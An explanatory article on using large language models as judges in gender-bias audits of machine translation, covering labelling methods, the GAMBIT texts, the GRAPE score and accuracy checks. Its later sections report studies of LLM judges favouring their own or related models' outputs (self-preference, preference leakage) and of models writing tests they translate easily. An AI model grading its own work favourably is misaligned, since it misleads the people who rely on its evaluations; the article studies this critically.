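# Using large language models to label occupations and gender in bias audits

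## What is being labelled, and why use a language model to label it?

Audits of gender bias in machine translation measure which jobs a system assigns to men and which to women when the original text doesn't specify gender. A sizeable audit has thousands of texts to label, and in the last few years researchers have given much of that work to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models carry gender stereotypes of their own, so their labels may have the same bias as the translations being audited.

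*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) includes Google Translate's Greek translation of an English sentence in which a doctor, a nurse, a CEO, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner walk into a bar. The English doesn't indicate anyone's gender, but in the Greek the doctor (*ένας γιατρός*), the CEO and the plumber are men, and the nurse (*μια νοσοκόμα*), the secretary and the cleaner are women.

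The Greek noun *γιατρός* can mean a doctor of either sex, but the article before it must be masculine, like *ένας*, or feminine. In languages with grammatical gender, nouns fall into classes such as masculine and feminine, and articles and adjectives change form to match. Many of these nouns don't refer to people; *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) gives the example of the sun, which is masculine in Hindi. When a noun names a person, the form normally follows that person's gender, so the Italian for "I am a nurse" uses *infermiere* for a man and *infermiera* for a woman. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) distinguishes these languages from English, where gender shows mainly in pronouns, and from Finnish and Hungarian, where even the pronouns are neutral. Problems arise when a translator working into a language with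 grammatical gender has to specify a gender that the source text leaves out. A source text that gives no cue to the gender of the person it mentions is a gender-ambiguous source.

### Why one translation proves nothing

When an English sentence doesn't indicate a doctor's gender, a Greek translation can make the doctor male or female, and either is correct. Rescigno and colleagues accept either choice in any single case and look at the totals. In their English–Italian test, a translation model called TowerInstruct assigned a gender to 250 mentions of people whose gender the English left open, making 215 masculine and 35 feminine. If both genders were equally likely, there would be about 125 of each, and chance does not explain a gap that wide.

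The masculine default is the use of masculine forms when gender is unknown, and researchers find it almost wherever they look for it in translation. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English test sentences and had three models translate them into Italian. When the gender in the output could be identified, it was masculine 75% to 86% of the time. Newer and larger systems also favour the masculine. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. Every system they tried favoured masculine forms, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate. The systems mostly used masculine forms for housekeepers, although women hold 96.5% of those jobs in the Basque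 Country. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

That exception makes the bias harder to describe, because real systems mix the masculine default with stereotypes. Google Translate once rendered "you are beautiful" in French with a feminine adjective and "you are smart" with a masculine one, which *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) gives as an example of bias without any translation error. An audit needs many texts for each job to show how this mixture varies by occupation. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used 9,805 English texts, about 22 for each of the 436 groups in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. On average, the systems they tested gave the same gender to more than 80% of the translations in 374 of those groups. That gender was usually masculine, but it was feminine for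 midwives and nurses. The audit covered six systems and two target languages, so there were nearly 118,000 translations to read.

### What the audit has to extract

Each of those translations needs an occupation label and a gender label. Occupation detection means finding the words that name someone's job. Gender attribution means deciding whether the text presents that person as masculine, as feminine or not clearly as either. The gender label describes the wording, not a real person. For example, *la doctora* is labelled feminine because the phrase is grammatically feminine in Spanish.

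With an LLM judge, a program sends a large language model the text and a written instruction, the model returns labels, and the program tallies them. The judge's role is separate from that of the audited system, the translator or text generator whose bias the audit measures, though one model can fill both roles. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple judge. It receives an English sentence, its translation, one person mentioned in the sentence and the gender that person should have, and it replies that the translation is accurate or inaccurate. Other judges do more. For instance, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues use a judge that also finds the occupations, as well as their gender.

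Software could label gender in text long before large language models existed, and at much lower cost. Each older method works in some cases, and the reason to use a language model depends on the cases where those methods fail.

### Counting words

The simplest method counts words from a fixed list. One list for English has nine masculine entries (he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy, boys) and nine feminine counterparts, and the measure is the ratio of the two totals. Counting pronouns suits translation into English quite well, because the pronoun carries all the information the audit needs. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, fed Google Translate Hungarian sentences such as *ő egy orvos*, where *ő* can mean either "he" or "she", and got back "he is a doctor".

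Some texts contain no gendered pronouns to count. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), an early study of Google Translate, reports a fair number of English outputs without one, particularly in translations from Basque. Text that a model writes directly in English can lack them too. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open model OLMo 3 write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. Of the 9,600 narratives whose prompts stated the worker's gender, 15.9% were in the first person and contained no "he" or "she". Instead of counting pronouns, the team used a small language model to label gender, and its label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases.

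The method fails more thoroughly in Spanish. Translating the word list does not help, because Spanish marks gender on nouns, articles and adjectives, and most of those words have nothing to do with people. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) used an LLM to label 1,000 Spanish sentences from the European Parliament. It found 3,531 masculine nouns and pronouns and 3,131 feminine ones, which looks nearly balanced. But only about a tenth of those words referred to people, and of these 541 were masculine and 136 feminine, a ratio of about four to one. Standard grammatical software can tag a noun as masculine, but it has much more trouble telling whether the noun refers to a person.

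Spanish also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so *doctores* may include women. Derner and colleagues deliberately count such plurals as masculine because they see the convention as part of how women disappear from text. Another team could reasonably decide otherwise. Researchers have to make this choice whatever counting method they use, and if they use a language model, they have to state the choice in the prompt.

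### Aligning the translation with its source

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presents a widely used alternative. Its test set, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences, each with people identified by role and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation that uses *el doctor* gets her gender wrong. To detect these errors automatically, one program matches each English word to its counterpart in the translation. A second program, a morphological analyser, identifies the gender of the matched word from its ending or article.

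Native speakers checked the results for six systems and eight languages, making 9,600 annotations. The automatic labels agreed with theirs 87% of the time on average. The speakers agreed with each other only 90% of the time, partly because some translations were incoherent, so 87% is close to the highest agreement the method could be expected to reach.

An analyser that looks only at a noun and its article tends to make errors where the written form doesn't show the gender. Hebrew spells the male and female "baker" identically unless the text includes vowel marks. French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel for both genders. Some nouns, such as Spanish *sastre* (tailor), have no separate feminine form. In such cases, a person reading the whole sentence might still learn the gender from a later adjective.

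The pipeline is still in use. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark for language models, uses the 2019 analysers. Manna and colleagues use the same approach and, unusually, report how often it fails to find a gender, which was in 9.4% to 12.8% of translations, depending on the model. The method counts each of these as a translation error. They judge that these cases do not change their broad conclusions. That seems right for the large gaps between masculine and feminine accuracy, but less so for small differences between systems, such as the 1.5 points in overall accuracy between two of the three models they compared. The method also needs to be given the English word to follow, which is marked in every WinoMT sentence but not in ordinary text.

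### Matching against a list of expected terms

Some benchmarks come with human translations in which annotators have marked the gendered words. A program can then search a system's output for each marked word or its opposite-gender form. Coverage is the share of marked words it finds in either form, and accuracy is the share of those that have the right gender.

A word can have more than one correct translation, though. "Professor" may become *profesor* or *profesora* in Spanish, but it may also become *maestro* or *maestra*. If the annotators marked one pair and the system used the other, the program finds no match and skips the case. Lee and colleagues report that at least 20% of the samples in each benchmark they scored this way went unevaluated. On one benchmark, the program evaluated 67% of ChatGPT's translations.

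Skipping the sentences that term matching cannot score overstates ChatGPT's gender accuracy, because the system does worse on them. When Lee and colleagues ran their LLM judge on every sentence, it put ChatGPT's accuracy at 94.7% on the sentences that term matching could score and 79.9% on the rest. The second figure depends on the judge, which agreed with human annotators 93% of the time in a separate check on 200 English–Spanish translations, half of which term matching could not score.

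### Paying people

Human annotators can deal with synonyms, shortened articles and stray adjectives, but they are slow. For the Italian figures from Rescigno and colleagues, a trained linguist went through the English and two sets of translations sentence by sentence and placed about 3,000 tags, covering one language pair and two systems. Nobody is likely to do the same for 118,000 translations, and the work would have to be repeated for each new model.

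By comparison, Derner and colleagues spent about $70 to have GPT-4 Turbo label eight samples of 1,000 Spanish sentences each, or less than a cent per sentence. To test the model, they also labelled 100 sentences by hand and compared its answers with their own.

### Scoring the judge

Comparisons like that one use three measures. Suppose people have checked 100 occupations in a set of translations and labelled 90 as masculine and 10 as feminine. These are the gold labels. The judge labels 6 of the 10 feminine forms correctly and the other 4 as masculine. It also labels 2 of the 90 masculine forms as feminine.

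- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: 88 masculine plus 6 feminine out of 100, or 94%.
- Precision for the feminine label is the share of the judge's feminine labels that are right: 6 out of 8, or 75%.
- Recall for the feminine label is the share of the truly feminine forms that the judge caught: 6 out of 10, or 60%.

Despite its 94% accuracy, this judge mislabelled four in ten of the feminine forms, which are what the audit is meant to count. It would report 8% feminine forms when the true share is 10%. When a judge also has to find the words, Derner and colleagues count a missed word against recall and an invented word against precision.

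### A judge with the same habits

Errors like those in the example may follow stereotypes, which would make them matter more than random errors. LLM judges are known to have other kinds of bias. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists a preference for their own output, sensitivity to the order of the options, and verdicts that change with the wording of the prompt. Lee and colleagues, who propose using LLMs to judge gender, found that ChatGPT and Llama 2 by default translated people of ambiguous gender as masculine by about nine to one.

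Sometimes the model used for labelling is also one of the models being audited. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their judge, and Claude 3.5 is also one of the six translators they audit. By its own labels, it chose the masculine in roughly 94% of its gendered French translations and 96% of its gendered Greek ones. In the Basque study, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the occupations and was also one of the audited systems, but Murillo and colleagues took the gender from the article or the noun's ending.

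In French, *l'architecte* may be a man or a woman, and if nothing else in the sentence shows which, the right label is "not clear". A judge biased towards male architects may answer "masculine", and the audit will then attribute the judge's bias to the translator. An auditor cannot assume that every judge has the same bias and subtract a constant to correct for it. When Gadhia and colleagues left the worker's gender out of the prompt, OLMo 3 wrote a higher share of women characters than US employment figures show, in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

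Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Their main reply is that spotting a job title and reading its gender is simpler and less ambiguous than translating, so a model's bias is less likely to affect the result. They also cite COMET, a family of learned translation metrics, as a precedent for using language models this way. The main reply is convincing for *la doctora*, where the two words show the gender. It is much less convincing for *l'architecte*, where the result depends on whether the judge will answer "not clear" when that is correct.

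## How does the judge find occupations and assign their gender?

The judge in Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' pipeline first has to find the occupation, and most of the pipeline's engineering goes into checking that the occupation is really in the text. The judge then assigns a gender, and it is allowed to answer "not clear".

The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sees only the translation, not the English source. It gets two messages in the same chat, one about occupations and one about gender. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis et al., 2025) gives an example of the English source texts: "The Professor delivered an engaging lecture on quantum mechanics to a packed auditorium." A French translation can begin with *Le Professeur* (masculine) or *La Professeure* (feminine). If the audited system wrote *Le Professeur*, the judge should report one occupation and label it masculine.

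### Finding the occupation

In the opening message, the team tells Claude to list every occupation title that the text states explicitly and to briefly define each one. The message includes a worked example about a butcher and a lawyer, in the same language as the translation. If the text mentions no occupation, Claude has to reply "No occupation found."

While developing the pipeline, the team found that Claude sometimes listed jobs that nobody in the text had. Given the French or Greek equivalent of "The supplier complained to the call center", it might list a customer service representative, presumably because they work in call centers. The team therefore has Claude copy each title as it appears in the text, and a program searches the text for that title using fuzzy string matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. This method tolerates small differences, which helps in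 Greek, where noun endings change with the noun's role in the sentence. The program discards "customer service representative" because nothing in the example sentence resembles it.

String matching doesn't help with "She is a master in her craft". Claude listed "master" as an occupation, and the word is there. This is where the definitions come in. A program compares each one with the official job descriptions in ISCO-08, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors *a* and *b* agree:

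cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a definition scores below 0.8, the program drops the occupation. A definition of "master" as a highly skilled person describes no particular job, so it should fail.

ISCO-08 suits this check because every group has a written description. Each added digit in a code narrows the group, so 2 stands for professionals, 22 for health professionals, 222 for nursing and midwifery professionals and 2221 for nursing professionals. The codes also let the team pool different titles for the same job and look up employment figures. Newer jobs, such as content creator and prompt engineer, may not fit any group well.

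The definition check is easier in this audit because the team knows which occupation each English text mentions, so the program compares Claude's definition only with known candidates. On ordinary text, the program would have to search all 436 descriptions, and a vague definition would have many more chances to match one of them. The team leaves ordinary text to future work.

Both checks can only remove occupations, so neither recovers one that Claude overlooks. If the audited system turns the job into a different one, the definition may score below 0.8, and the case is then left out of the count.

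An uncaught detection error can look like gender bias. In the Basque study, Murillo and colleagues got their strongest feminine result in Spanish for *ertzain*, a Basque police officer. The translation model MADLAD-400 had often translated the word as *la Ertzaintza*, the police force itself, which takes a feminine article. The apparent preference for policewomen came largely from counting these mentions of the force as mentions of female officers.

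### Assigning the gender

In the next message, the team asks Claude for the gender of each occupation it found and allows three answers: masculine, feminine or not clear. Claude "must be certain" and have "a clear indication" before it chooses a gender, so it should label doubtful cases "not clear".

The prompt doesn't define what counts as a clear indication of gender. It has no rules about articles, noun endings or adjectives, so Claude has to work out which words matter. That flexibility can help when the noun doesn't show gender, because a judge that reads the whole sentence can use other words. In the Russian versions of the professor sentence, the noun is *профессор* for both genders and only the verb differs, *прочитал* for a man and *прочитала* for a woman.

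The worked example in this message, "He is a butcher, and he is a lawyer", is a weak point because both jobs are labelled masculine, so Claude gets no sample answer of "feminine" or "not clear". Language models tend to copy patterns from the examples in a prompt, so more varied examples would have been safer. This probably had little effect on the team's own test texts, where the judge's accuracy was nearly perfect.

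String matching and the comparison with ISCO-08 check only the occupation. No program checks the gender label, so any errors in it are included in the count.

### The texts behind the audit

No existing dataset had gender-ambiguous texts for a wide range of jobs. Real corpora covered only 43 of the 436 ISCO-08 occupation groups, so the team built its own English source texts, called GAMBIT.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 9,805 texts. For each group, the team asked for five kinds of short text: stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Each text had to mention the given occupation and no other, and leave the gender unclear. The statements average about 21 words and the presentations about 118. Experts then reviewed the dataset.

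Having one occupation per text simplifies counting, since any gender label the judge returns should belong to a known job. It also makes labeling easier than it would be on real text. A newspaper story about a hospital might mention a surgeon, two nurses and a spokesperson, and the judge would have to label each person's gender separately.

Claude wrote the audit's source texts and was also a translator and the judge. If its English descriptions of engineers subtly suggest men, every system receives the same hint, so comparing the systems won't reveal it.

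### Turning labels into a bias score

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues summarise the labels with a measure called GRAPE, short for Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs. For a gender *g*, it compares the observed share of translations, *p*, with a reference share, *r*:

GRAPE(*g*) = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

Zero means that the gender appears as often as the reference predicts, and 1 means twice as often. At −1 the gender never appears.

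Suppose a system translates 100 texts about librarians, and the judge labels 72 masculine, 18 feminine and 10 not clear. Excluding the "not clear" cases leaves 90 translations, 80% masculine and 20% feminine. The auditor can compare those shares with an even split between men and women, or with employment figures. The second row below assumes that 25% of librarians are men.

| Reference | Masculine GRAPE | Feminine GRAPE |
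|---|---:|---:|
| Parity (50% men) | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 | (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.60 |
| Labour statistics (25% men) | (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 2.20 | (0.20 − 0.75) / 0.75 = −0.73 |

Both rows use the same translations. Masculine forms appear 1.6 times as often as they would at parity and 3.2 times as often as they would if they matched the labour statistics.

Under the ideal of parity, men and women should appear equally often when the text doesn't specify gender. Labour statistics instead test whether the translations match the gender split among people who do the job. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. If 90% of secretaries are women, a system that uses feminine forms for 90% of secretaries has a bias score of zero against the statistics, but 0.8 towards feminine forms against parity.

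Using labour statistics also means choosing a country. The team uses European Union survey data for France and Greece from 2011 to 2023, although French speakers live in many other places. Farkas and Németh, who studied Hungarian-to-English translations, compared them with employment in both the source-language and the target-language countries. The French and Greek figures are also less specific than the texts because they stop at three-digit ISCO-08 codes, so nurses and midwives share a single reference figure.

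GRAPE scores are hard to compare across jobs when the reference comes from labour statistics, because the maximum score is 1 at parity but rises steeply as the reference share shrinks. In the Basque data, men hold 3.5% of housekeeping jobs, so the maximum for masculine forms is near 28. Murillo and colleagues report a score of 23.4 for housekeepers in Spanish. That score corresponds to about 85% masculine forms, which would score about 0.7 against parity.

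For the majority gender, the scale shrinks instead. If women held 80% of nursing jobs, a system that made every nurse feminine would score 0.25. Murillo and colleagues report a feminine score of 0.18 for nurses in Spanish and conclude that feminine overrepresentation is very weak compared with masculine overrepresentation. The masculine skew in their data is real, but the comparison exaggerates it because a heavily female job can't produce a high feminine score.

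Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues leave out the "not clear" labels because their references have only two categories. On average, fewer than 15% of the translations kept the gender ambiguous, but leaving them out still affects the score. If the ten unclear cases were kept in the total, the librarians' masculine share would be 72% and their masculine score against parity would be 0.44 instead of 0.60. Leaving out unclear cases can also hide a difference between systems. A system that produced 32 masculine, 8 feminine and 60 unclear translations would also score 0.60, even though it mostly avoided assigning a gender.

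### What the audit found

The six systems were Google Translate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the small language model EuroLLM, and three open translation models: M2M100 and two sizes of NLLB. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues report these masculine scores for the whole set of texts:

| System | French, parity | Greek, parity | French, labour statistics | Greek, labour statistics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
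| NLLB-600M | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| M2M100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Google Translate | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

A parity score of 0.92 means 96% of the gendered translations were masculine. Even NLLB-1.3B, the least skewed system, used the masculine 83% of the time in French and 79% in Greek.

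The team concludes that most systems produce masculine forms nearly twice as often as real employment would suggest. This describes the French results better than the Greek ones. Five of the six systems produce masculine forms 1.8 to 1.9 times as often in French, while the range in Greek is about 1.4 to 1.7. The Greek scores are lower mainly because the Greek reference contains more men, about 57% compared with 51% for French, as calculated from the table.

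Those totals give little information about individual jobs. In France, women made up more than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in 2023, yet most of the systems made over 80% of these secretaries masculine in French. With a reference of 10% men, that gives a masculine score of at least 7.

Each system also usually gave an occupation the same gender across translations. On average across six systems and two languages, one gender accounted for more than 80% of the translations for 374 of the 436 occupations. The count ranged from 285 for NLLB-1.3B to 427 for Google Translate, both in Greek. In 293 of the 374, every gendered translation had the same gender. Only about 30 occupations had a more even mix, with each gender accounting for between 30% and 70% of the translations. Changing the format or context of the text usually made little difference, so a system that made a plumber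 masculine in a news report would generally do the same in a short story.

The exceptions to the masculine default were mostly the same across systems and in both languages. They included nurses, midwives, and supervisors of cleaning and housekeeping staff. The systems defaulted to the masculine for visual artists and secondary school teachers, occupations that people tend to see as neither male nor female.

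To test this pattern, the team used Eva Shinar's 1975 ratings of occupations on a scale from most masculine to most feminine. For jobs with masculine or neutral ratings, all six systems strongly favoured masculine forms. For jobs with feminine ratings, the parity scores ranged from −0.23, for Claude in French, to 0.46, for Google Translate in Greek. Seven of these twelve scores were above zero, so masculine forms were often more common even for stereotypically female jobs.

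The team then asked whether the systems follow stereotypes more closely than employment. Across 59 broader occupational groups, they correlated each system's feminine scores with Shinar's ratings and with the real share of women. EuroLLM's Greek translations, for instance, had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings and 0.64 with employment. The team says the fit to stereotypes is consistently closer, but NLLB-1.3B in French has a correlation of 0.41 with both. The other eleven gaps run from 0.03 to 0.13, which is small for 59 groups, and all twelve comparisons use the same groups, so they are not independent. A study by Farkas and Németh makes the result more believable. Using different languages and a Hungarian survey of how people perceive jobs, they found that Google Translate's choices were closer to those perceptions than to employment statistics.

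A high correlation shows only that the jobs with more feminine translations tend to be the ones with more women. A system can have a high correlation and still translate every job mostly as masculine. EuroLLM had the highest correlation with French employment, 0.65, but made about 93% of its gendered French translations masculine.

Several of the audited systems are old, but newer ones also default to the masculine. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models tuned for translation. When the English gave no gender cue, the models chose the masculine in 73.0% to 90.6% of French cases. TowerPlus had the highest figure, even though it was also the best of the three at following "he" or "she" when the sentence contained one.

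The skew doesn't extend to everything a language model writes. OLMo 3's English stories leaned towards women, and Gadhia and colleagues found that this lean grew with training. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the final version's odds of making a worker female were about three times the base model's.

The method may not carry over to every language with grammatical gender. Filandrianos and colleagues extended GAMBIT to eleven target languages by having Claude write a masculine and a feminine version of each text. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) objects that Icelandic has few masculine and feminine pairs of occupation terms, citing earlier work in which 381 of 394 terms were masculine. For a nuclear power plant operator, Claude invented a word and used it in both versions, adding "(fem.)" to one. An audit that counted masculine nouns in Icelandic would find a heavy masculine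 bias even in a flawless translation.

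## How accurate is the judge, and how good is the test?

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested their pipeline on 29,415 French and 29,415 Greek texts, each written to mention one occupation with a chosen gender. Claude nearly always found the occupation and labelled the gender almost as reliably.

| | French | Greek |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occupation accuracy | 99.93% | 99.92% |
| Gender accuracy | 98.30% | 99.53% |
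| Texts with a wrong gender label (calculated) | about 500 | about 140 |

The last row includes roughly 20 texts per language in which Claude missed the occupation, because the team counts a missed occupation as a gender error too.

The team built its own test because existing datasets with gendered occupations, such as WinoBias, cover few jobs and only English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the texts and then labelled them. The gold label is the gender the team requested for each text. People reviewed about 20% of the texts and found no faults.

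The reviewers checked a fifth of the 29,415 texts, or nearly 5,900. If they picked them at random and missed nothing, the share of faulty texts in the whole set is very probably below one in a thousand. In that case, most of the 500 French errors must be the judge's own. Claude also doesn't automatically agree with itself, since it misread the gender in hundreds of texts it had written to specification.

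The French error rate is more than three times the Greek one. A likely reason is that French more often leaves gender unmarked, as in *l'architecte*, where a Greek article would usually show it. The audit's results fit this explanation, since in the first version of the paper (March 2025) the judge labelled roughly 10% to 15% of the French translations "not clear" and fewer than 10% of the Greek ones.

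### Clearer texts than the audit's

The team told Claude to mark the requested gender with "pronouns, direct mentions, or other linguistic cues". Texts written this way tend to show the gender several times. The French stories average 113 words and the presentations 119, so a judge that misses a gendered article will usually encounter a pronoun or an adjective later. Even the short statements average 23 words.

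An audited translation may show a person's gender in only one word. In *l'architecte est satisfait du projet* ("the architect is satisfied with the project"), the only sign that the architect is male is the missing *e* at the end of *satisfait*. A test full of pronouns is weak evidence that the judge labels such sentences correctly, though it may.

Machine translations also contain mistakes that fluent text doesn't. A weak system might produce *le professeur est arrivée*, with a masculine article and a feminine participle, and the judge's instructions don't cover such a case. The audit includes some small, older systems, such as the 418-million-parameter version of M2M100, so such mistakes probably occur in it. Claude's own French is unlikely to contain many of them.

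The occupation figure has a different weakness. Every test text contains an occupation, and the program is set up to expect a particular one. While developing the pipeline, the team noticed that models were especially prone to mistake ordinary words for occupations when a text contained no occupation. The 99.9% therefore measures how rarely the judge misses an occupation that is present, but not how often it would find one in a text that has none. This hardly matters for this audit, but it would matter to anyone who ran the pipeline on newspaper articles.

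### What a single percentage can hide

The team reports one gender accuracy per language, with no separate figures for masculine and feminine forms or for stereotypically male and female jobs. But the test contains many feminine texts, so the overall accuracy would be noticeably lower if the judge did very badly on them. If a third of the French texts are feminine, the judge labelled about 95% of those correctly even if all 500 errors fell on them. So the test shows that the judge is not generally bad at recognising women in clearly written French.

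An overall score of 98.3% doesn't rule out a judge that is bad at recognising women in particular jobs. There are about 67 French test texts for each of the 436 occupation groups. If a third of those are feminine, a judge could mislabel half of the feminine texts in more than 40 heavily male occupations and still get that score. An audit with that judge would exaggerate the masculine default in the jobs where people expect to find it. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the labels already exist, so the team could break down the score by gender and occupation with very little extra work.

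It is also unclear whether the test checked the "not clear" label. In the main text, the team says the test covers masculine, feminine and, "where possible", gender-neutral forms. The appendix of the later version lists only masculine and feminine as the genders the team requested, while the first version also lists "non-specific".

The size of the test suggests that the team used all three. The total of 29,415 is exactly three times 9,805, the number of English texts in the audit. It is also odd, so it can't divide into equal masculine and feminine halves. But "where possible" suggests that some occupations have no neutral version, which would make an exact three-way split unlikely. A count of the requested genders in the released data would show whether the team used all three.

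How much the accuracy figures show about the "not clear" label depends on how many of the test texts are neutral. If a third are, the judge must have correctly answered "not clear" for at least 95% of those in French and 98.6% in Greek, even if every error fell on them. That would be evidence of its accuracy on its most doubtful label, and the team could emphasize it more. If no texts are neutral, the test contains no evidence on that label. Some parts of the audit depend heavily on the label. In the first version's French results, the judge chose "not clear" for 3% to 6% of the short statements but for 22% to 34% of the conversations, depending on the system.

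### When the judge writes its own test

The gold labels come from the team's requests, and people checked a sample, so the test doesn't simply compare Claude's answers with its own judgments. The remaining concern is that Claude wrote the texts. When asked for a text about a woman plumber, it will probably use cues that it can easily interpret, and another writer might use different ones.

There is some evidence for this kind of effect in translation. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. The models translated the texts better when they had been asked to write a reference translation along with the source text, rather than the source text alone, as if they were avoiding sentences they couldn't translate well. For Bemba, Gemini's error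 score fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while Claude's fell only from 4.1 to 3.9.

The same researchers then looked at what happens when one model both writes the test and scores the translations. On average across four languages translated into English, each of the three models ranked its own translations first. To separate the two roles, the researchers replaced the model's scores with those of an independent translation metric. Most of Claude's bias appeared when it also did the scoring. With the independent metric, Claude ranked only 0.09 places better among the three models on its own test texts than on the other models' texts. With Claude's own scores, that advantage grew to 0.55 places.

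Those figures probably overstate the danger for French and Greek. Xu and colleagues trace much of the bias to repetitive writing in languages the models handle poorly, and they describe such model-specific patterns as minimal in languages with plenty of data. French is clearly one of those languages, and Greek is much closer to French than to Bemba in the amount of data available. However, Xu and colleagues have little direct evidence about French. They chose languages the models handle poorly, partly because all the models score almost perfectly on the ones they handle well, which makes any bias hard to measure.

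### Would Claude go easy on its own translations?

Since Claude also wrote some of the translations it labels, it might show self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to rate its own output more favourably than it deserves. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among twelve judge biases and calls it self-enhancement. The six judges tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, either pick the better of two answers or score an answer. Gender attribution involves neither task, so such findings don't transfer directly.

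A closer comparison comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges look at one output at a time and decide whether it meets a stated criterion, yes or no. For two of the benchmarks, a program can check the right answer, so the researchers know when the judge is wrong. They take the outputs that fail a criterion and work out how often the judge wrongly passes them. Self-preference is then a ratio:

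ratio = (rate of wrong passes for the judge's own outputs) / (average rate of wrong passes for unrelated models' outputs)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a benchmark with criteria such as "no commas", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.32). That is no sign of self-preference, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest amount. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether a program would pass a given test, Claude's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20.

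Better programmers make subtler mistakes, which could raise the ratio even without favouritism. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were to judge. Claude's ratio still ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 across the groups, though the highest figure is very imprecise.

Labelling gender seems more like checking for commas than working out what a program will do, because the evidence is usually visible in the text. When it is, Claude has little scope to favour itself. The doubtful cases are ones like *l'architecte*, where the judge has to notice that neither the article nor the noun shows gender.

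GPT-5's result also shows that the pipeline's high accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference. GPT-5 got 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts right and still had the strongest self-preference of the twelve judges. Even a small number of errors can disproportionately favor a judge's own outputs. The test of the gender pipeline can't reveal self-preference because Claude wrote all of the texts, and measuring it requires texts by other models for comparison.

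Still, it isn't obvious what self-preference would mean for a gender label. In the studies above, a judge could favour a model by giving it a win, a higher score or a pass. But when the source is ambiguous, a masculine translation is no better or worse than a feminine one. The judge is given only the text, and its instructions don't mention a bias audit, so there is no apparent reason for it to favour one label when judging its own translations. The published scores don't suggest favouritism either. Measured against parity, Claude was the third least skewed of the six systems in French and the fourth in Greek. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what scores an independent judge would have given it.

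Claude seems more likely to infer gender from stereotypes than to favour its own translations. If it assumes *l'architecte* is a man, it will probably do so in Google Translate's output as well as in its own. A comparison between systems might then still be valid, even though the overall measured level of masculine bias was too high.

### Related models

Choosing a different judge may not avoid the overlap, because the two models can still be related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the model being judged had been trained on output from the judge or a related model. They call the resulting favouritism preference leakage.

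In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained small student models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students in pairs. Their score measures how much higher a judge's win rate for its own student is than the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. With students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage isn't inevitable.

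When the judge was switched from the model that wrote the training data to a closely related one, such as from GPT-4o to GPT-4 Turbo, the 23.6% fell to 8.9%. With more distantly related models from the same company, it fell to 2.8%. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another Claude model would therefore be a weaker safeguard than using a judge from a different model family.

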